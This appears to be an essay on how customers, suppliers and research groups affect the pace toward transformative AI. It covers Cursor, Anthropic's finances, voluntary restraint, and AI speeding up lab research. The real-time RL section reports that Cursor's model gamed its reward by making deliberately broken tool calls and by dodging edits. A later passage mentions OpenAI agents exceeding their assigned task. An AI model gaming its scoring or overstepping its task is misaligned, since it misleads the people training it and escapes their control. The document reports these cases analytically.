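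With Composer 2, Cursor clearly moved from applying capabilities to advancing them. To find out whether training had taught the model to solve new problems or had only made it more reliable, Cursor gave it several attempts at each problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. Both this count and the average score rose during training, so the model was probably learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable. This evidence comes from the company selling the model, and with more attempts the model might have solved those problems before training too. But its lower price is a capability gain regardless, because capability includes how cheaply a system does something.

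This probably did little to bring transformative AI closer. GPT-5.4 was already slightly better, the labs could do the same kind of training themselves, and Cursor's report mostly combines methods others had published. Composer 2.5, which followed in May, came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Researchers at frontier labs had little reason to switch to it from their own models.

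### What users' reactions are worth

A practice task can imitate a programmer's computer quite well, but imitating the programmer is much harder. Cursor could avoid this problem by training its Composer model on the reactions of real programmers using its product, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collected billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turned their responses into scores, adjusted the model's parameters, checked that the new version was no worse on a set of tests, and released it. Each cycle took about five hours.

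In a comparison on live users, the training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%. The model also answered 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and reflect how pleasant the agent is to work with at least as much as what it can do.

The model also learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because the scoring didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring. A product firm that wants to train on its customers' reactions therefore also needs people who can find such faults.

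Users' reactions could have a larger effect if a frontier lab obtained them. They serve the same purpose as the training environments that suppliers like Mechanize sell, and customers provide them for free. According to 鲍, Musk wrote that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. Musk gave no measurements, and he was about to buy the company behind Cursor.

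### The sale to SpaceX and OpenAI's notice

In April 2026 SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee instead, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX decided in June to buy Cursor and completed the purchase on 14 August. By then Cursor was helping to train a much larger model from scratch on SpaceX's chips, with ten times as much compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Grok 4.5, which Cursor had built with SpaceX's AI division, was already available in Cursor's editor; *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) dates it to July.

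This was a bigger step than Composer 2, because Cursor's engineers and data now contributed to a frontier lab's general models. Cursor's sales alone could account for the price SpaceX paid, so we can't infer from it how much the data was worth. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, put Cursor's annualized revenue in May at $4 billion. SpaceX therefore paid about 15 times revenue, while investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than 20 times.

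On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Musk's companies as the reason. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI was protecting its models from a competitor, but the episode also shows what happens when one supplier withdraws. Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in the editor. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that users could also keep using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly.

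OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended that access on 12 November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family.

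### Where a customer's money goes

Most firms that use AI, such as law firms and banks, pay for subscriptions and never train a model. Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much of this money went into building stronger models. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware, some of which are estimates, with the operating losses in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

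| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Left of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 2 cents | 66 cents |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |
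| Share of running costs that revenue covered | 35% | 96% |

Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2026, whereas investors had paid for most of it in early 2025. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. Each dollar from a customer therefore contributes far more to research now than each dollar from Cursor did in 2025.

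OpenAI has depended more on investors. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and lost $21 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Fortune (2026). Its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which left about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue for all other expenses.

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but also a net loss of $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the loss largely to computing costs. Those can't be the main cause, because they came to nearly $10 billion for the quarter, well below revenue. Most of the company's loss in the first half came from an accounting rule. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did loans that its investors could exchange for shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. The same rule probably explains much of the third-quarter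 loss.

Future spending depends more on investors' and managers' expectations than on this year's sales. Anthropic has commitments of more than $895 billion, about half of which fall due before the end of 2030. Its five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. But the company can cancel some of these contracts, including a lease of SpaceX's chips that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. If sales disappointed, Anthropic could cut back before 2030.

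Customers also help a lab raise money. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's share sale could bring in as much as $100 billion, or about $1.50 for each dollar of yearly revenue. If investors paid in proportion to revenue, a customer who spends $1 million a year would add a one-time $1.5 million to the sale. But a company that already has $131 billion might have bought the same things without the extra money.

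For the industry as a whole, other sources of money matter more than Anthropic's customers. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, many times what those customers pay. Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres with profits from search, advertising and office software, so a firm that stopped buying AI but kept its other contracts with them would still help fund their AI.

### Why revenue and capability come apart

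Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before over roughly the same period, a large change but far less than twelvefold. Much of the extra revenue came from existing customers. The Indian Express reports that a group of customers who had spent $100 one year earlier now spent about $900.

A modest gain in reliability can have this effect. A firm lets only a few programmers try an agent that fails too often, then gives it to everyone once it fails less often. Each user may also then pay for more computation. TechTrenches cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary query.

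Revenue growth can also slow while capability improves. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, $11.6 billion over the next three months and $16.8 billion between July and September, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revenue therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 in the second quarter but 1.4 in the third, although the company kept releasing better models. The article raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. A shortage of chips is another possible reason, since Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply. Lower prices may also have contributed. Opus 5.5, released in September, is more capable than Opus 5 but costs about 40% less per task, so it brings in less money for each one.

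So we can't assume that 1% more revenue produces 1% more progress. Labs have to spend the money on chips or staff, and then use them to develop better methods or larger models. Each step takes time and has diminishing returns.

### A firm that pays $1 million a year

More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Suppose one of them spends exactly $1 million, and transformative AI is four years away. Anthropic earns $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

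share of revenue = $1 million / $68 billion ≈ 0.0015%

shift in the arrival date = 4 years × 0.0015% ≈ 31 minutes

This uses the formula for a lasting rise in the rate of progress. For such a small rise, the shift is the time remaining multiplied by the rise. The shift would be 8 minutes with one year left and almost two hours with fourteen years left.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and most of them make the result too high:

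- *The firm's share of revenue stays the same.* If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year and the firm's bill did not, its average share over the four years would be less than half as large, and the shift would be about 15 minutes. Existing customers' spending has recently grown almost as fast as total revenue, though, so a constant share may be realistic for a typical customer.
- *Progress rises in proportion to revenue.* If 1% more revenue speeds up progress by only half a per cent, the shift halves again, to 7 minutes.
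- *Anthropic's progress determines the date.* If it has a one-in-three chance of being the first to build transformative AI, and its progress doesn't affect the other labs, the expected shift is between 2 and 3 minutes.
- *Nobody takes the firm's place.* If other customers would buy four fifths of the capacity that the firm gave up, about half a minute remains.

The estimate could also be too low. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If Anthropic spent all of that on research compute, the firm's share of the research budget would be larger than its share of revenue. Using the third-quarter compute bill and the first half's split between research and serving, the estimate would rise from 31 minutes to a little under an hour. The calculation also leaves out the firm's data, which matters only if the firm's contract lets the lab train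 on it.

The makers of the software agent can do the same calculation with their own bill. If their product succeeds and they pay a lab $50 million a year, the starting figure is about 26 hours instead of half an hour. Developers who cancelled their Cursor subscriptions moved to Claude Code and paid Anthropic directly, which suggests that much of this money would reach the lab even without the agent's makers.

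### When many customers leave together

If customers who supply a share *s* of a lab's revenue all leave, and progress slows in proportion, the remaining journey takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long:

delay = time remaining × *s* / (1 − *s*)

A thousand firms that each pay $1 million supply about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue. By this formula, a boycott by all of them would delay transformative AI by 22 days if four years remained. That is only slightly more than a thousand times the delay one firm could cause alone, so acting together adds little beyond the sum of the firms' separate effects.

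A few large customers could cause a much longer delay by leaving. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. By the same formula, losing all five would cause a delay of sixteen months. Anthropic doesn't name them. If some of them resell Claude to other firms, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, those firms could buy it elsewhere.

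Even the 22 days are probably an overestimate. The thousand firms would withhold $250 million a quarter, as much as Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew in four or five days of the summer. Anthropic would also have enough cash to replace their payments for more than a century, if it spent the cash on nothing else. A boycott of this size would therefore slow research only if it changed what managers or investors expected from everyone else.

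The effect also depends on what the firms do instead. If they leave Anthropic for OpenAI, the money moves from one lab to the other. Choosing between rivals can also matter less than it seems to. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, so a customer who chooses Claude over Grok still helps to fund the company that trains Grok.

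If the firms stop using AI altogether, the lab will have spare chips. Anthropic runs its research and its service on the same pool of compute, and has had more demand than it can meet. It could sell the freed capacity to waiting customers and lose almost no revenue, or it could use the chips for research. If it used them for research, the boycott would speed up research at first and slow it only later, when the missing revenue meant fewer new chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the slowdown could be well over a year away.

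### Does wider use need stronger models?

A firm that only applies AI might argue that it doesn't need a stronger model. Existing models can do far more work than most businesses have given them, and companies take years to reorganize around a new tool. On this view, society could get much of the economic benefit of AI from today's models while researchers work on safety. Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, so a lab that stopped training new models could also stay very profitable, at least until a competitor offered something better.

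The reply is that labs also spend customers' money on developing new models, so customers who are content with today's model still help pay for its successors. At least two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

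That reply is right about frontier labs, but a firm can buy AI elsewhere. Rubio-Licht reports that many customers, tired of rising bills, are turning to open-weight and more efficient models. A firm that runs an open-weight model on rented chips pays a frontier lab nothing and keeps its data. It may still pay the model's developer or help a lab behind the frontier grow, but such labs do much less than the leaders to bring transformative AI closer. The firm may give up little on routine work, as Cursor found when it built a competitive coding model on Kimi at a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6. But Cursor went on to train ever larger models, and a firm that does the same can no longer claim that it only applies them.

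The choice of supplier matters less if transformative AI is only a year or so away. Little of the money customers pay today will have bought working chips by then, and the lab can't use its existing chips for research while customers are using them. If transformative AI is ten years away, even a customer who only wanted the current model will have helped pay for several generations of chips.

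## MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic as cases of holding back alone

Research groups can withhold ideas and models, not only money as a customer can. Three groups that feared transformative AI would arrive too early withheld their work without waiting for others to join them. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, stopped publishing most of its research. Conjecture wrote rules to keep its discoveries from spreading. Anthropic kept its first chatbot private until a competitor had released one.

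### MIRI's unpublished research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The research was theoretical. MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions about how a machine could pursue a goal and to find ways to build AI that people could understand from the start, not to beat existing methods on speed or performance. Soares still worried that the work could advance AI capabilities as a side effect. MIRI might find an idea like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. That makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could safely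 publish such an idea. Or it might find one like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but which researchers relied on to develop image recognition. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

Soares also expected secrecy to help the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders. But he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what their money paid for, and people working on the same problems elsewhere would lose a source of ideas.

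Soares acknowledged that the policy made less sense if AGI was close, because a new theory takes years to influence practice. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported limited progress on its secret research, and it later turned mainly to persuading governments and the public. Secrecy may not have been the reason for this limited progress, since research this speculative often fails. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes an insider who thought MIRI had been too cautious even with other safety researchers and should have shared more. MIRI had feared that the way Soares and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought about AI would spread through these researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work, but the insider saw too little evidence for this.

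MIRI's secrecy also had no apparent benefit. The labs made progress by training ever larger transformers, and MIRI's work was so different that they would probably have ignored it had it been published.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture trained and experimented on large models, so its staff were more likely to discover something that a lab could use. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers *infohazards*, meaning information that would speed up the development of AGI, such as code that trains models faster. The policy also forbids staff to reveal Conjecture's interest in a published technique for faster training, because doing so could draw other people's attention to the technique.

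Every project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while members of certain groups, such as another safety organisation, may know about a private one. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior managers.

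The policy limits the number of people who know a secret because a single person can give it away:

chance that the secret survives = (chance that each person keeps it)^(number of people)

If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to 21%.

Conjecture knew that its rules would slow its own research. It wrote that asking many people about one's work helps a lot, and that almost all ideas are valuable only because they help other people think. Sharing information also keeps two teams from doing the same project.

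Outsiders can't tell what the policy achieved, because if Conjecture kept dangerous ideas secret, it would look the same to them as if it had never had any. If a lab later found one of those ideas, Conjecture's secrecy would only have delayed it until then.

### Anthropic's first Claude

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* quotes a similar statement that Anthropic considered no area of research automatically safe to publish, and weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk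 of speeding up AI.

Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If it had done so in June 2022 and Claude had been as popular as ChatGPT, the investment boom could have started almost six months earlier. Christiano and Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI between one and sixteen weeks closer. Releasing Claude six months before ChatGPT would probably not have had a larger effect, so holding it back delayed transformative AI by perhaps sixteen weeks at most, and possibly not at all.

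Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith cites the company's costly past steps to avoid pushing the frontier as evidence that it was genuinely reluctant to push it. Carlsmith is a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help decide Claude's character and values. The commercial damage did not last, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion by autumn 2026.

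### Anthropic's move to the frontier

According to TechCrunch, Anthropic was telling investors by April 2023 that it planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and claimed that the model beat GPT-4 on several tests. In the discussion of *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3*, one commenter argued that beating GPT-4 slightly on a few chosen measures a year after it came out would hardly speed up the race. Another replied that the perception mattered more in many ways. By 2026 Anthropic was regularly releasing some of the most capable models in the world.

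Some early investors apparently believed that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier. Employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a promise. Carlsmith thinks that if Anthropic did make such a promise, breaking it counts against trusting the company. But he distinguishes this from sincerely intending to hold back and later changing one's mind.

Anthropic's main reason for competing is that a leading lab can do things for safety that others can't: study the strongest models, show the public how they misbehave, and set standards that other labs copy. To remain a leading lab, it needs products that people want to buy. Carlsmith thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. There is some evidence that labs copy each other's standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible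 Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own. But leading companies had also been asked for such policies before a summit in Britain, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

In 2025 a critic from within the AI safety field argued that Anthropic's leaders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of Anthropic's founders worked on the January 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with size. The critic wrote that the group had increased training data 100-fold and compute 10,000-fold in three years. No other company was prepared to train such models on so much text, and the critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product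 like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The critic also objected to Anthropic's lobbying against parts of a California safety bill that would have let the state act before any harm occurred.

The estimate of a few years is probably too high. Google already had PaLM more than seven months before ChatGPT came out, although GPT-3 may have encouraged Google to build it. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong but gave few details. The criticism is more convincing for 2019 and 2020, when few groups were trying to build very large language models and Amodei's team was harder to replace.

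Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards for stronger models. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if a pause would only let a rival take the lead, but the old pledge was meant for that situation, and a company has the strongest reason to rewrite a voluntary rule when following it would hurt the company most. A few months before the change, Carlsmith had written that companies' ability to revise such policies showed the limits of relying on them, especially as competition intensified. He also wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

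### If somebody else would do it anyway

Philosophers have long argued about whether people may do harmful work that someone else would otherwise do. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find a job. An older colleague can get him one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

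If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for their own actions. George has built his life around certain convictions, and he can't be expected to set them aside whenever somebody else's plans make that the most useful thing to do.

Carlsmith faced a similar choice, although he expected to do useful safety work in the job. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, but that this does not mean Anthropic should shut down alone. He also thinks a person can do good at an organisation that does harm overall, though he warns that employees should by default expect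 to strengthen whatever their employer is doing.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse mainly in terms of consequences. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. Later they feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover answers that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of the hundred villagers, which adds up to a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a company can't ignore its effect on the arrival date just because that effect is a few minutes.

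The bean example doesn't settle George's case, though. If a bandit stays at home and another man takes his place, the villagers lose just as much. Glover accepted that "someone else would do it anyway" is sometimes a good excuse, but thought people overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

Replacement is also often incomplete. The harm George prevents by refusing is

harm prevented = George's contribution − what his replacement adds

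and what the replacement adds depends on where he comes from. If he leaves another weapons laboratory that can't fill his old post, the world has one weapons chemist fewer than if George had taken the job. If he was unemployed, George's refusal changes little, and if he works harder than George would have, it makes things worse. A competitor who builds the software company's agent in its place must likewise take engineers off other work, some of which might have advanced AI as well.

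Another reply is that people can share responsibility for a harm even if they made no difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which so many planes took part that each crew contributed very little. He argues that people who intentionally join a common project are accountable for what the group does. By this standard, Mechanize, whose founders set out to automate all work, bears more responsibility for the arrival of transformative AI than a firm that only wants to fix its customers' code.

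One early investor in Anthropic defended his decision by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors, and that he could spend his returns on safety. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, turned down an opportunity to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Those reasons would hold even if another investor had immediately taken his place.

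Some people argue that a lab should follow the rule it would want every lab to follow, because all of them would be safer if nobody raced. Carlsmith replies that some companies seem determined to go ahead whatever the others do. One lab's restraint can't influence them, so it would not bring about the safety that would come from nobody racing.

### When the least cautious actor decides

Holding back also fails if many people can release the same thing and one of them does. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call a version of this problem *the unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several groups each discover a method and honestly try to judge whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic by chance, and the most optimistic group decides for everybody, because nobody can take back a published method.

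If each group has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, and their mistakes are independent, then

chance that somebody publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(number of groups)

Suppose publication would do one unit of harm, and the error in each group's estimate of its value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. A single group will then mistake the harm for a benefit 16% of the time. With five groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. To bring the risk for five groups back to 16%, each would have to publish only if it estimated a benefit of at least 0.8 units.

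So a group that is alone in wanting to publish should suspect its own judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend that it consult the others or defer to them. Conjecture's rules similarly prevent one optimistic employee from publishing alone. But the rules also block harmless work. If five team members each independently have a 90% chance of approving a harmless result, all five will approve it only 59% of the time, and the outsiders must still agree.

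The model fits research groups that care about the effects of publication better than it fits companies with something to sell. A competitor may release an agent without asking whether the world would be better off. Better judgement about the risks would not fix this, because the problem is the competitor's incentives. The makers of the agent still have a reason to consult informed people who don't share their financial interest before publishing a method nobody else has.

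### The case against withdrawing

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* accepts that slowing AI can sometimes be worthwhile. It distinguishes government rules and agreements among labs, which could slow many developers at once, from withdrawal by individuals. When only worried people withdraw, AI progress slows a little and those who remain are less worried on average.

According to the essay, this would have several drawbacks. Labs with fewer worried employees would hire fewer safety researchers, and safety researchers elsewhere would have less compute and poorer access to the best models. Their findings would also be less likely to reach the people building those models. Governments might also take the danger less seriously, because warnings are more persuasive when they come from leading AI researchers. If every leading researcher who worried about AI had left the field, those who remained could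 truthfully tell a government that experts saw no need for a pause.

The argument gets stronger if workers are easy to replace. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers worry about catastrophe. If 100 of them leave and the lab quickly hires 100 people who don't share their concern, it works about as fast as before, but the worried share falls from 20% to 10%. If the lab can't replace them, it slows down, which is part of what withdrawal was meant to achieve.

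A safety researcher who replied to the essay agreed that these downsides were real but wanted people to weigh each case separately. The researcher thought someone who joins a lab to promote safety should keep checking whether they have any influence and whether social pressure is changing their views. The researcher also thought it was clearly right to keep some ideas unpublished. If an idea is correct and anyone who builds AGI will have to discover it, a safety researcher can wait until somebody else publishes it and then discuss it freely.

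The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. The author thought that fear of causing harm makes people too ready to believe in vague dangers and too sceptical of vague benefits. The researcher called this a really bad plan, because some work speeds up AI a great deal for a tiny safety benefit, and people who have decided not to think about timelines won't notice.

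The researcher's position seems more reasonable, particularly because the essay never estimates how much time withdrawal would gain. The essay also relies on the prediction that people who took the risk very seriously would build the first AGI with "utmost caution". Anthropic's weaker pledge is some evidence against that prediction, because even a company with many worried employees gave up a burdensome form of caution when it had close competitors.

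The case against withdrawal is weaker for outside firms. The agent's makers have no say in a lab's safety policy, and if they drop their product, no lab loses a cautious employee. They might lose some influence over how their own customers use AI, or over industry standards for agents. But they can't justify building the agent by citing good they could do only inside a lab.

### Building some capabilities before others

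A firm can choose to advance only the capabilities that help people defend against attacks, oversee AI systems or make better decisions. For example, it could build tools that find security flaws, screen orders for dangerous DNA, check an agent's actions or forecast the effects of a policy. Supporters of this approach point out that one firm can speed up a useful tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one often takes agreement among many firms. Finishing a defence a few months sooner could be enough to have it ready before the attack it is meant to stop.

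This benefit is also smaller when another firm would soon build the same tool. Businesses and governments would pay for better forecasts anyway, so a firm that builds a forecasting tool may only bring it forward by weeks or months. Tools that few customers want, such as those that help safety researchers study a model's goals, may depend more on one firm's decision to build them.

The side effects are hard to predict, as with METR's tests. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. These tests help outsiders to oversee the labs, and Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts because of METR's findings. But a good test also gives developers a target, and a chart showing rapid progress can attract investors. One commentator on AI safety thinks METR's founder has underestimated how much the organisation speeds up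 AI. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and it may be small, because the labs have their own tests and commercial reasons to want agents that can work for longer.

The software company could turn its agent into a reviewer that looks for mistakes in code written by other AI systems. Customers could oversee those systems better, and the company would still have a product to sell. It would also keep paying a lab for every review. Reinforcement learning needs reliable automatic scoring, so a lab could use a good reviewer to grade its next model's attempts at programming. The company could forbid this in its contracts, but a lab that had seen the product work might build a similar reviewer.

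## The pauses of 2026 and whom the proposed limits cover

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. MIRI and Conjecture had already held back, but they were at the margins of the field, while OpenAI and Anthropic largely set its pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had hardened his view. OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

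This second development also affects outside firms. If AI does more of the research inside the labs, progress depends less on outside methods and tools, so an outside firm would slow it less by holding back.

### How much of the research AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. It also asks each new model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

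Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked only moments when people went wrong, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

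In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones, in which case Claude produces less than a quarter of the progress.

Workers' own estimates are less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers thought AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate these gains. At Anthropic, users of the best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The company as a whole sped up far less,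 partly because researchers who write code quickly still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Even the eightfold increase in code is hard to interpret, because METR (2026) showed in July that it fits two situations. Claude may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending much of the saved time on other work because more code was of little use to them. Or it may have sped up coding much less, with each extra piece of code worth more.

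METR's autumn assessment tried to measure the whole company instead. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's training data, unreleased models and staff interviews. The benchmark scores gave the 1.9-fold speed-up, but METR's overall estimate was roughly twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

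Anthropic's own estimates had been lower, at least 1.5 times the old pace when it released Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the case for a lasting speed-up depends on models Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

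The estimated doubling could be too high or too low. Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement in work that is hard to check, and progress in the comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up further. Anthropic also did not let METR compare the compute devoted to capabilities with that devoted to safety, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

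### When the feedback sustains itself

A lab that now works twice as fast will not necessarily keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would go on speeding up even if a lab got no more people or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It depends on a loop with three links:

1. More research effort produces better methods.
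2. Better methods make models more capable for the same training compute.
3. More capable models add to the research effort.

Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives the condition:

return to research × capability gained from better methods × research effort gained from capability > 1

The return to research is how fast methods improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% gain in the efficiency of methods adds about 0.065 points. To reach the threshold, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% (1/0.065). Judging by the gains AI engineers report, the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

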